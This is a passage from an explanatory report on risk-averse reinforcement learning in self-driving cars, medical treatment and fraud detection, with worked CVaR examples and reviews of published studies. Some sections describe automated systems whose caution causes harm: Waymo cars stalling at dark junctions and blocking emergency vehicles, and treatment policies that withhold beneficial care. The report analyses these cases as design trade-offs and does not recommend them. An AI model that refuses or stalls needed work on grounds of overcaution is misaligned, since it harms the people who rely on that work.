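Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires and other researchers can check. It adjusts the figures for human drivers to match the streets its cars use most, and raises the figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about a third of them. The figures for human drivers leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) also reports a concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

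The figure for serious crashes rests on very few events. Waymo had 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 instead of 58. If the expected number for human drivers is exact, the data are still compatible, because of chance, with any reduction from about 85% to 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

None of this improvement can be credited to a risk-averse objective. Waymo has not said that it uses one, and the comparison pits a whole system against human drivers. A Waymo car has lidar, radar and a validation layer, and it does not get tired or drunk. To isolate the effect of a risk measure, Waymo would have to compare two versions of its software that differed only in the objective, and it has published no such comparison.

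Several incidents show where caution still falls short. Waymo recalled its software in May 2025 after its cars hit gates and chains, and again in December after they drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school.

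The Santa Monica crash is a real case like the junction example with the van. Hard braking helps once the child is visible, but the car has to choose its speed earlier, when it can only estimate the chance that a child is there. A more risk-averse objective could lower that speed. It would do little to stop the car hitting a chain across a driveway if the car did not recognise the chain.

### When caution is the hazard

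Other drivers can run into a car that slows down or stops to avoid a collision. Suppose the driver behind the creeping car at the junction sometimes fails to notice how slowly it is moving and bumps into it, for a return of −50. If such bumps happen on more than 3.8% of crossings, CVaR at 5% favours going at normal speed. A designer who leaves them out of the simulation will train a car that creeps too often.

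Waymo's record gives weak evidence of this problem. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers. The share is higher mainly because other crashes have fallen even more, and Waymo still has only about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected from human drivers. Waymo's figures do not show how many of these crashes happened because its car braked unnecessarily.

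The comparison also leaves out crashes that involved no contact with the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes don't count untouched vehicles either. For example, it excludes a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a cyclist. It also excludes delays to ambulances.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution, and it is harmless when one car uses it, but hundreds of cars using it at once can block the streets. San Francisco's fire department had already complained in 2023 that stopped driverless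 cars were getting in the way of its fire engines.

If the return covers only the car's own trip, a stopped car gets just a small penalty for lost time, even when it is blocking a fire engine. A more risk-averse objective makes this problem worse, because stopping appears to carry no chance of a large loss.

### Whose risk goes down?

The rewards in these simulations rarely depend on who gets hurt. Tang and Li and their colleagues deduct 50 points for a collision no matter whom the car hits. A car trained this way can become safer overall while shifting risk from its passenger to a cyclist.

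Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist while a motorcycle approaches in the other lane. The table gives each person's chance of serious injury, in cases per million. Each crash injures one person, and both manoeuvres take the same time.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Motorcyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Move out into the other lane | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

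Passing close has the better average return because it leads to fewer injuries. CVaR at 1% gives the same ranking, since injuries this rare lower it in proportion to their total probability. Risk aversion about the return therefore does not protect the cyclist, who bears all the risk of overtaking that benefits only the passenger.

*An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) addresses this with a planner that estimates a separate risk for each road user. Each risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. The planner then scores each path by several principles. Keeping the total risk low favours passing close, while giving priority to the person in the greatest danger and equalising the risks both favour moving out. The planner also takes into account who is responsible for creating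 the danger, and limits the risk it may impose on anyone. A limit of 3 in a million would rule out passing close.

The three researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Its behaviour depends on the weight given to each principle, and choosing those weights is a moral judgement that crash data cannot settle. The planner also needs a good estimate of how badly a collision would hurt each person, when the car may not yet have identified that person as a cyclist or a pedestrian.

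## What has risk aversion achieved in medical treatment?

Treatment systems mostly learn offline from old hospital records, because trying doubtful doses on patients would be unethical and often illegal. These records do not show what would have happened under a treatment the doctors did not give.

This can make rarely used treatments look better than they are, just as some hazardous cells looked safe in Löhr and colleagues' car simulation. Suppose each patient in a group has an 80% chance of survival whichever treatment they receive. If 500 of them received one treatment, its recorded survival rate will be close to 80%. If only three received it, there is a 51% chance that all three survived, which would make the recorded rate 100%. Among ten such rare treatments, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record, and a system that picks the highest estimate will choose it. The error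 also spreads to earlier states, because the Bellman equation calculates their value from the action with the highest estimate in the next state.

A common remedy is conservative Q-learning, which adds a training penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments rarely found in the records. Because this penalty guards against knowledge uncertainty, it applies to a rare treatment even if that treatment works the same way every time.

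### Which treatments lead to a dead-end?

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for treatments to avoid rather than for the best one. Patient records may show that a treatment went badly for similar patients even when they can't show which treatment would have been best. The paper's method, Dead-end Discovery, searches for dead-ends, where death is certain, and for the treatments that lead to them.

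It learns two value functions, each estimating the return after a given treatment if all later care is the best possible. The only reward is −1 for death in the first function, Q_D, and +1 for recovery in the second, Q_R. Neither function discounts later rewards, so −Q_D is the lowest achievable chance of death after the treatment, and Q_R is the highest achievable chance of recovery.

Fatemi and colleagues prove that

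−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D,

where P_D is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead-end, F_D is the chance of immediate death, and M_D is the chance that the patient dies later despite the best care. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a dead-end and a 10% chance of killing the patient at once. In the other 30% of cases, the best care would save nine patients in ten. The lowest achievable chance of death is then 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 73%. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

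The rule for choosing treatments is

share of the time a policy chooses the treatment ≤ 1 + Q_D.

The right-hand side is the patient's best remaining chance of success, so a policy should choose the treatment in the example at most 27% of the time. Therefore, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

This rule is only weakly cautious. If one treatment offers a 90% chance of survival and another 60%, the rule still allows the worse one up to 60% of the time. In a dead-end, it sets every limit to zero. No policy can obey that, because giving nothing also counts as a treatment. The rule can exclude the most dangerous options, but doctors need another way to choose among the rest.

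Q_R can serve as a check on Q_D because the two neural networks are trained separately and make different mistakes. If the estimates were exact and every patient either died or recovered, Q_R would always equal 1 + Q_D and add no information. Neural networks of this kind tend to overestimate values, which here means underestimating the danger. Fatemi and colleagues note that this leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers.

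### What the sepsis records showed

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to records of 19,611 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records came from one database and covered 44 measurements in four-hour steps. The 25 possible treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were in the training data.

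In one study, neural networks flagged 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients 24 hours before death, with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. The study reported that these treatments reduced the patients' chance of survival, but nobody has shown that they did harm. A "red flag" meant only that the estimated chance of death was at least 25%, far below the certainty that defines a dead-end.

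Long-lasting red flags better distinguished patients who died from those who survived. About 33% of patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. However, 89% of those who died had no red flag in their first eight hours.

The researchers also examined the records of 74 patients who died and 77 who survived, aligned by the time of the first flag. The estimated values fell 4 to 8 hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, although better-rated treatments were available. The two groups had looked alike until then, so Fatemi and colleagues infer that the choice of treatment may have pushed some patients into a dead-end. But doctors give more of both when a patient gets worse, so the same pattern would appear even if the treatments were harmless. Patients with similar records can also differ in ways that nobody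 recorded.

A state can appear to be a dead-end in the records because treatment was stopped. The researchers counted the last recorded point as death, including cases where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually withdrew care from patients in a certain state, nearly all of those patients will have died, and the state will look hopeless even if treatment could have saved some of them.

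Fatemi and colleagues reported that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. If those percentages apply to the whole test group, the system flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. A hospital might stop treating patients whom the system flags as lost, but the researchers warn against denying treatment based on the flags alone.

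### Ten more hours of warning

Two years later, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaced each average with a full distribution of returns and raised flags based on the distribution's CVaR. It also added the penalty from conservative Q-learning. Clinicians can choose the level α, and a lower α gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

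On records of 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer version of the same database, the new method raised flags 10 hours earlier on average. This is partly because CVaR is never above the average, so it falls below the same threshold sooner. The flags also came earlier by a similar amount for patients who survived, whose flags were false alarms.

Killian and colleagues made a fairer comparison, across all possible thresholds, with a score called the AUC. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating survivors from patients who died.

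| AUC | Without conservative penalty | With conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Single average (original method) | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Full distribution | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The new method was better at telling the groups apart, but adding only the conservative penalty to the original method gave most of the improvement.

CVaR itself could have contributed little if the networks had learned the true distribution. For Q_D, every patient's return is either −1 or 0. If p is the chance of death, then

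CVaR at level α = −p/α, or −1 if p is greater than α.

At α = 10%, a patient with a 3% chance of death scores −0.3 under CVaR instead of −0.03. Flagging patients at −0.3 would therefore select the same patients as flagging them at −0.03 in the original method. Changing α only moves the threshold, except that all patients whose chance of death exceeds α get the same CVaR score. The improvement probably came from better estimates, since learning a distribution can make training more accurate.

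By the same formula, a treatment with a higher chance of death never has a better CVaR when survival is the only outcome that counts. A risk measure can therefore change the choice of treatment only if the return also includes something else, such as months of life or disability, or if the probabilities are uncertain.

Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments. In 2023 they were working with clinicians to apply the method to real problems. A December 2026 search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no later tests of either version, though medical journals may contain some.

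### Static and iterated risk measures in an HIV simulator

Many RL researchers use a simple simulator of drug treatment for HIV. The state consists of six measurements of cells and virus in the blood. The system chooses the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days. How well the drugs work varies randomly from step to step.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) compared static and iterated risk measures on a 1,000-day treatment task. The objective gave 40% of the weight to the average return and 60% to CVaR at 10%. The static systems applied this objective once to the whole 1,000 days, while the iterated ones applied it again at every step.

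On the researchers' scale, 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. The names in the table refer to the underlying learning methods, and each figure is the average of five training runs. These systems learned by trying out treatments in the simulator:

| Learning method | Objective | Average | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Static | 100.3 | 53.8 |
| DSAC | Iterated | 87.9 | 30.8 |
| DSAC | Risk-neutral | 81.2 | 27.7 |
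| AC | Static | 55.0 | 16.2 |
| AC | Risk-neutral | 48.1 | 10.8 |

The next group learned offline:

| Learning method | Objective | Average | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC | Static | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| TD3BC | Risk-neutral | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| IQL | Risk-neutral | 58.4 | 19.6 |
| CODAC | Iterated | 49.1 | 10.9 |
| OAC | Static | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| AWAC | Risk-neutral | 46.7 | 3.5 |
| ORAAC | Iterated | 35.0 | 1.9 |

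A static system performed best in both groups, but the learning method mattered more than the risk measure. Offline, the best static system beat the best iterated one by 33 points of CVaR. Risk-neutral TD3BC beat that iterated system by 26 points, so the static objective added only about 6. In the first group, the weaker static system did much worse than the iterated one.

Moghimi and Ku changed only the risk measure in a simulated trading task, and the iterated version was more cautious and earned less on average. They did not report such a comparison for HIV treatment.

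The offline test was also easier than learning from a hospital's records. Its data came from an RL system that experimented freely in the simulator until it was 40% as good as the expert, so it includes the results of bad treatments that no doctor would try. Hospital records lack this information.

### What has come nearest to patients?

Three systems published in 2025 came closer to use, but none of them has an objective that its developers describe as risk-averse.

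| System | Objective | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVISS, for vasopressin | Highest average reward | Past records | Lower odds of death when doctors' choices matched the system's |
| GLUCOSE, for insulin after heart surgery | Reward that penalises low blood sugar, with no stated risk measure | Past records and expert ratings | Higher estimated reward than the doctors |
| iNCDSS, for insulin in type 2 diabetes | Not stated in the trial report | Randomised trial | Control of blood sugar no worse than under senior doctors |

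The largest study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined patients with dangerously low blood pressure from sepsis who were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first drug. Doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers trained an RL system on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. Including the patients used for testing, the study covered 14,453 people at 232 hospitals.

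In records from 227 other hospitals, the system would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. When doctors' choices matched the system's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is an association in old records, and no patient received vasopressin because the system recommended it.

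*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system that recommends an hourly insulin dose on the first day after heart surgery. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. GLUCOSE combines conservative Q-learning with an estimate of the full distribution of returns, but the researchers do not describe choosing doses by CVaR, and they judge the policy by its average estimated reward.

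Most of its caution comes from that reward. Blood sugar between 140 and 180 mg/dL earns 0.2 points, and the score falls to −1 at 70 and at 220. A reading of 100 scores about −0.49, the same as a reading of 203, although the researchers count anything from 70 to 180 as good control. There is also a small penalty that grows with the square of the dose, and doses are limited to 10 units an hour.

GLUCOSE's estimated average reward was −0.63 on 649 patients from other hospitals, compared with −1.02 for the doctors. The gap was more than three times as large on the researchers' own test data, but that figure overstates GLUCOSE's advantage because they had trained 200 versions and kept the one that did best on that data.

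Specialists also assessed the doses for 20 patients. GLUCOSE's doses were closer than the original doctors' to the doses recommended by two endocrinologists. Two senior intensive care doctors, who did not know where each plan came from, rated GLUCOSE's plans as at least as safe as the human plans. These ratings are useful, but they concern what experts expected to happen to patients who had already left hospital.

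Only the insulin clinical decision support system (iNCDSS) was tested in a randomised trial that changed patients' care. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to one of two groups for five days. Doctors reviewed doses recommended by the system in one group, while senior doctors set the doses themselves in the other. Patients in the system's group had blood glucose in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% in the other group.

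The adjusted difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to count the system as no worse if the lower end of the interval stayed above −6. The system met that criterion, but the trial did not show that it was better.

Ying and colleagues describe the system as AI and do not mention RL or any risk measure. Doctors accepted 752 of its 760 recommendations, so the trial largely tested the system's own doses. No patient in either group had severe low blood sugar. But with only about 75 patients in the system's group, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% over five days, so the trial provides little evidence about rare disasters.

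RL has been used with patients elsewhere. Desman and colleagues cite a small 2023 trial of RL for controlling blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised trial of a system that encourages people to be active. A badly timed suggestion to take a walk does far less harm than a wrong dose, so such a system can learn by experimenting on its users.

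### Why matching the system may not save lives

The main weakness of the vasopressin result is confounding, in which something else may influence both the treatment and the outcome. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on the source of each infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

An odds ratio close to the one in the study could arise even if vasopressin had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, half have an infection that surgeons can drain quickly, and 30% of them die. In the other half, 50% die. Doctors happen to follow the system's advice for 60% of the first half and 40% of the second. Deaths are then 38% among patients whose treatment matched the advice and 42% among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 0.85.

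The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. They calculated that a hidden factor would have to be linked to both matching treatment and death by a factor of at least 1.46 to explain the whole result. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Hidden differences of that size are plausible in intensive care.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave every part of the reward equal weight. However, the association had the same direction across the outside databases, and two checks for false associations found none. There is a good case for a trial, which the researchers call for, but not yet for changing treatment.

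A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning patients to treatments at random. Patients with easily drained infections are then split between the groups in similar numbers, even if nobody records the source of the infection.

### How can anyone score a policy that nobody used?

Researchers also use old records to estimate the return a new policy would have earned. Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to records in which the doctors' choices were typical of the new policy. If the new policy makes no random choices, a record gets zero weight when even one of the doctors' decisions differs from the policy's. If such a policy agrees with the doctors on 95% of hourly decisions, independently from hour to hour, only 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%, of three-day records will match throughout, so 10,000 patients provide about 250 usable records.

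The vasopressin system's estimated advantage was 31 points overall, with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 test patients from California, the interval ran from −48 to 129, which is too wide to show which policy was better.

Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a network on the records to predict the new policy's return. It uses every record, but it must estimate the results of treatments that doctors seldom gave from few examples, so it can repeat the error that made those treatments look attractive. Desman and colleagues used it to evaluate GLUCOSE.

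*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how unreliable these scores can be. The researchers trained a conservative system to choose steroid doses. Fitted Q-evaluation gave its policy an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.84 for the doctors.

The doctors' figure is too high for the reward the researchers describe. Survival earns 1 point and death −1. Since 38.6% of the patients died, these average about 0.23. In one version of the reward, improvements in organ function and blood sugar add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over the seven days. Even if every patient got the maximum, the average would be only 1.28. Either the evaluation overestimated the doctors' results by more than half a point or it used a different scale. Either way, the new policy's advantage of 0.10 means little.

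*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such problems partly to the lack of a standard procedure. It says earlier work often used strategies that may lead to inaccurate evaluations and to overfitted policies, which suit the quirks of one set of records. A standard procedure would help with both, but it could not supply data on what would have happened to the same patients under other treatments.

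### When caution means withholding treatment

The steroid system recommended less treatment than the doctors gave. In records from other hospitals, doctors gave steroids to 46.5% of patients on the first day, and the system recommended them for 21.5%.

This looks cautious, since steroids weaken the immune system. But Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, so their data could not show what happens to people who never receive any. Doctors also tend to stop steroids when patients recover, so days without steroids will often precede survival, and a system could wrongly learn that not giving steroids saves patients.

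A penalty on unfamiliar treatments keeps a system close to what doctors did before, but does not make it give less treatment in general. The familiar option is safer for the patient only if the doctors' habits were good. If doctors used to overtreat, the system will tend to overtreat as well. If they used to start vasopressin too late, a strongly conservative system will penalize early vasopressin because the records contain few examples of it.

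Desman and colleagues note that fear of low blood sugar leads to cautious insulin dosing, which can cause high blood sugar. High blood sugar after heart surgery is associated with infections, kidney damage and death. In the data used to develop GLUCOSE, 7.6% of patients had at least one reading that was too low, and 47.8% had at least one that was too high. Ying and colleagues list fear of low blood sugar among the reasons why fewer than a third of patients on insulin reach their treatment goals.

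GLUCOSE gave less insulin than doctors did when blood sugar was below 180 mg/dL and more when it was above 200. Its reward penalises both low and high blood sugar. A reward that penalised only low blood sugar would produce a system that gave almost no insulin but appeared very safe by its own measure.

Risk measures can also lead to undertreatment even when the reward is sound. Suppose a patient will live for 12 months with standard care. A stronger treatment gives 90% of patients 24 months, but the other 10% die after one month. Average survival with the stronger treatment is 21.7 months, but its CVaR at 10% is one month, so a system that maximises CVaR at that level would withhold it. The patient would lose nearly ten months of life on average to avoid a 10% chance of early death.

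### Who should set a patient's tolerance for risk?

In this example, CVaR at level α equals 24 − 2.3/α months when α is at least 10%, and the stronger treatment scores higher when α is above about 19%. A system set to 15% would therefore withhold it, while one set to 25% would recommend it. Doctors cannot determine from medical knowledge which level is right. A patient who wants to attend a wedding in six months may reasonably refuse the treatment, while another may accept the risk for a chance to live a second year.

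The patient should make that choice wherever possible, but few people could choose a value of α, and they shouldn't have to. A doctor can describe the outcomes and ask whether the patient would accept a 10% chance of dying within a month for a likely extra year of life. The answer can guide the decision directly or set α for later decisions of the same kind.

The same problem arises earlier, when the reward is designed. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) review 46 studies and warn that a system's reward may not reflect what patients or clinicians want. They write that survival is the usual goal, but side effects, cost and quality of life also matter. A designer who leaves these out has already decided for the patient, and changing α afterwards cannot add them to the reward.

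Killian and colleagues would let clinicians set the level for their warning system. This is reasonable if the alarm only calls a doctor to the bedside, because the staff know how many false alarms they can handle. It is much less reasonable if the same alarm leads to a decision to stop treatment, because a ward that prefers early warnings would then also give up on more patients who could have survived.

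Patients in septic shock are often too ill to say what they want. Relatives and doctors must then rely on what the patient said before, and the hospital needs a default for when nobody knows. A very low α is a poor default because it judges a strong treatment by its worst outcome while accepting the more certain losses of doing less. Using the average, with a reward that counts disability as well as death, seems easier to defend until there is evidence that a particular patient would choose differently.

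## Does fraud detection need risk aversion?

Fraud detection has the weakest case of the three applications for a risk-averse objective. A bank decides on millions of payments, most of the losses are small, and it can often refund the victim. A rule based on average losses usually works well for single payments. The case for risk aversion is stronger when criminals coordinate an attack, or when customers permanently lose their savings.

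### When is a payment worth checking?

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive the usual rule from two costs. Checking a payment costs a fixed amount c, because somebody has to investigate and contact the customer whether or not the payment is fraudulent. Missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment, A. If the probability of fraud is p, letting the payment through costs pA on average, so the bank should check it when pA is greater than c, or

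p > c/A.

If c is €5, the threshold is 5% for a payment of €100 and 0.1% for one of €5,000, so most of the payments the bank checks may be legitimate. The rule also requires probabilities that match real frequencies, which means that about 2% of the payments scored at 2% must be fraudulent. A score that only ranks payments by suspicion is not enough.

This version leaves out the annoyance to honest customers, which Höppner and colleagues say a designer can add. If stopping an honest customer costs f, a check costs c + (1 − p)f on average, and the threshold becomes (c + f)/(A + f).

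*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon whose rule also counts the profit the shop loses when it stops an honest order. If the profit margin is m and a missed fraud costs the shop the price minus the profit, the threshold is (c + f + mA)/(A + f).

| Costs counted | Threshold for €100 | Threshold for €5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| €5 for the check | 5% | 0.1% |
| Also €20 for stopping an honest customer | 20.8% | 0.5% |
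| Also a lost profit margin of 10% | 29.2% | 10.5% |

The margin matters most for expensive orders. It keeps the threshold from falling below 10%, whereas without it the threshold would shrink towards zero as the price rises, and the shop would check nearly every expensive order.

Applying CVaR to each payment would only make the bank check more payments. If the bank minimised the average loss over the worst 5% of similar payments, the threshold for checking would fall from c/A to 0.05 × c/A, as if every fraud cost twenty times its amount. For a €5,000 payment, the threshold would be a one in 20,000 chance of fraud, so the bank would check practically every payment of that size.

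*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if all mistakes count equally, then among classifiers that make no random choices, the one with the lowest average error also has the best CVaR, so CVaR gives no reason to choose a different one. A lower chance of error never gives a worse CVaR, just as a lower chance of death never does for treatments judged only by survival.

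### Independent frauds and coordinated attacks

Suppose a bank handles a million independent payments a day, each with a 0.1% chance of losing €100. It loses €100,000 a day on average, with a standard deviation of about €3,200. On the worst 1% of days, it loses only about €108,000 on average. As with a large fleet of cars, there is little risk beyond the average loss for a risk-averse method to reduce.

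Now suppose that on 1% of days a criminal group finds a weakness and the fraud rate rises twentyfold.

| Daily loss | Independent frauds | With attacks on 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Average | €100,000 | €119,000 |
| Standard deviation | €3,200 | €189,000 |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | €108,000 | €2,000,000 |

The attacks raise the average loss by 19% but make the worst days more than eighteen times as expensive. A bank that tracked only its average loss could easily overlook the attacks.

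If the bank notices an attack, the threshold rule still works. A €100 payment that normally has a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent has about a 9% chance when fraud is twenty times as common, which is above the 5% threshold. But the bank may not notice in time, because customers often report fraud weeks later.

The fraud team can also run out of time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where a transfer is final within seconds. The paying bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if no analyst has dealt with it by then, the transfer goes through. In the simulation, with analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of one rule's alerts expired before an analyst dealt with them. Moving the same working hours to the busy periods cut this to 2%.

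Victims lost about 12% of their money at the normal fraud rate under a rule that blocked the most suspicious transfers and sent others to analysts. When Zeimarani and colleagues raised the fraud rate fivefold without adding analysts, victims lost between 37% and 59%. An attack can therefore increase both the number of frauds and the proportion that succeed. The exact figures depend on how fast and how accurately analysts work, which the researchers had to assume because they had no public data on it.

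Risk aversion can matter when the bank decides how much to spend on preparing for an attack. In the example with a million payments, a reserve team that halved the losses on attack days would save €1 million on 1% of days, or €10,000 a day on average. A risk-neutral bank would pay up to €10,000 a day for the team. A bank that minimised only its average loss over the worst 1% of days would pay up to €1 million a day, which is far more than fraud costs it in total. A large bank that can absorb a €2 million loss has little reason to pay more than €10,000 a day. A small payment firm that would go bankrupt from such a loss should pay more, and one way to account for this is to add a limit on CVaR to the usual profit objective.

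### What have trained systems achieved?

RL suits the problem of limited staff, because an alert sent now uses up time that analysts may need later. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, trained an agent that picks one of eleven alert thresholds every hour. The fraud team can handle 500 alerts a day, and the bank drops any beyond that. The reward for each hour is

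(S − L) × H,

where S is the value of the fraud caught, L is the value missed and H is the hour of the day, from 1 to 24.

Multiplying by H discourages the agent from using up all the alerts in the morning. It also makes a fraud missed in the last hour count 24 times as much as the same fraud in the first. The reward leaves out false alarms, so alerts about honest customers matter only because they take up the team's time. The agent maximises the average total reward, with later hours discounted, and uses no risk measure.

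Shen and Kurshan tested the agent on card payments recorded from October to December 2016. Its net savings, meaning fraud caught minus fraud missed, were $334,158, which is 5.3% more than the $317,247 saved by the best fixed threshold. They report 6% because they measure the gains against the savings of the worst threshold. The agent learned to start the day with high thresholds, lower them during business hours and raise them again in the evening.

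Researchers at eBay have since trained systems that block payments directly. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* trains a system to maximize the value of fraudulent sales blocked minus the value of honest sales blocked. A constraint requires the system to stop more fraud, by value, before the card issuer's check than after it.

Under the eBay objective alone, blocking a payment gains its full amount if it is fraudulent and loses its full amount if it is honest. The best rule is to block any payment that is more likely fraudulent than not, whether it is for $50 or $5,000. Höppner and colleagues' rule blocks large payments at much lower probabilities of fraud, because they assume that stopping an honest payment costs only the price of checking it. That understates the loss, while the eBay objective overstates it, since a marketplace does not lose the whole price of a sale it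 refuses.

### Nobody knows whether a blocked payment was fraudulent

When a customer complains, a bank learns that it wrongly approved a payment, but it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. A system trained only on approved payments therefore learns from a sample that the previous system has already filtered, much as a treatment system learns only from the treatments doctors chose to give.

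A more cautious bank blocks more payments, which leaves a larger gap in its records of which payments are fraudulent. Suppose a bank believes that 10% of payments from new accounts are fraudulent and blocks them all, when the true figure is 1%. It will collect no evidence that it is wrong. To learn the true rate, it could approve a small random sample of these payments and accept the losses from fraud. If 10% really were fraudulent, approving 1,000 payments of €100 would lose the bank about €10,000.

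Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn from the blocked payments without approving any. Their training data from eBay contained 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments with unknown outcomes. A language model wrote the program that calculates the reward, trained a blocking system with each version and used the results to improve the program. For approved payments, the reward depends on the known outcome. For blocked payments, it depends on the latest fraud score, so the system earns points for blocking payments with high scores and passing those with low scores.

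They trained the system on payments from February 2026, used March payments to choose the best version, and tested it on payments from April to July. They set every system to the same recall, the share of fraud caught by value, and compared precision, the share of blocked money that was fraudulent. At 80% recall, the new system's precision was 55.15%, compared with 47.09% for eBay's production model and 50.41% for a system trained only on approved payments. For every $100 of attempted fraud, the new system would block about $65 of honest sales and the production model about $90.

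The improvement was much smaller within single months. At 80% recall, the change ranged from a loss of 0.62 percentage points in July to a gain of 3.51 in May. One likely reason is that the pooled test used the same settings for four months with very different kinds of fraud, while each monthly test used its own settings. The pooled comparison may be closer to real use, since a firm must choose its settings before it knows the outcomes. But neither test can show whether the system judged the historically blocked payments correctly, because those payments still have no labels.

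The system has no protection against unusually large losses. It tries to maximise value subject to a constraint on when it blocks fraud, and does not optimise CVaR. The winning reward program also limits each payment's reward to between −2 and 2 points. Unless eBay scales the dollar amounts down first, the penalty for missing a $5,000 fraud is no larger than the penalty for missing a $50 one.

### Has anyone built a fraud system that optimises the tail?

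Four searches of preprints in December 2026 found no fraud system, either trained or in use, that optimises CVaR or another tail measure. Banks may have such systems and keep them secret.

The closest match is a proposal for deciding whether to accept a login, reject it or ask for further proof of identity. Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, would minimise

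average total loss + β × CVaR of the total loss + λ × loss of privacy,

where β and λ set the importance of the last two terms. They argue that rare breaches dominate financial losses, but they have not yet implemented the model.

Their step-by-step procedure calculates CVaR separately for each login, while this formula applies it to the total loss from all logins. A coordinated attack makes many logins fail together, which shows up in the total. A system that assesses one login at a time would mostly just become stricter with everybody, like the bank that applies CVaR to single payments.

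*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), a paper from outside fraud detection, derives the decision threshold that minimises the CVaR of the losses from a classifier's errors. A bank could apply this result to coordinated fraud, but it would also need to estimate how often attacks happen and how large they get, and it may have seen only a few attacks.

### Criminals adapt to the threshold

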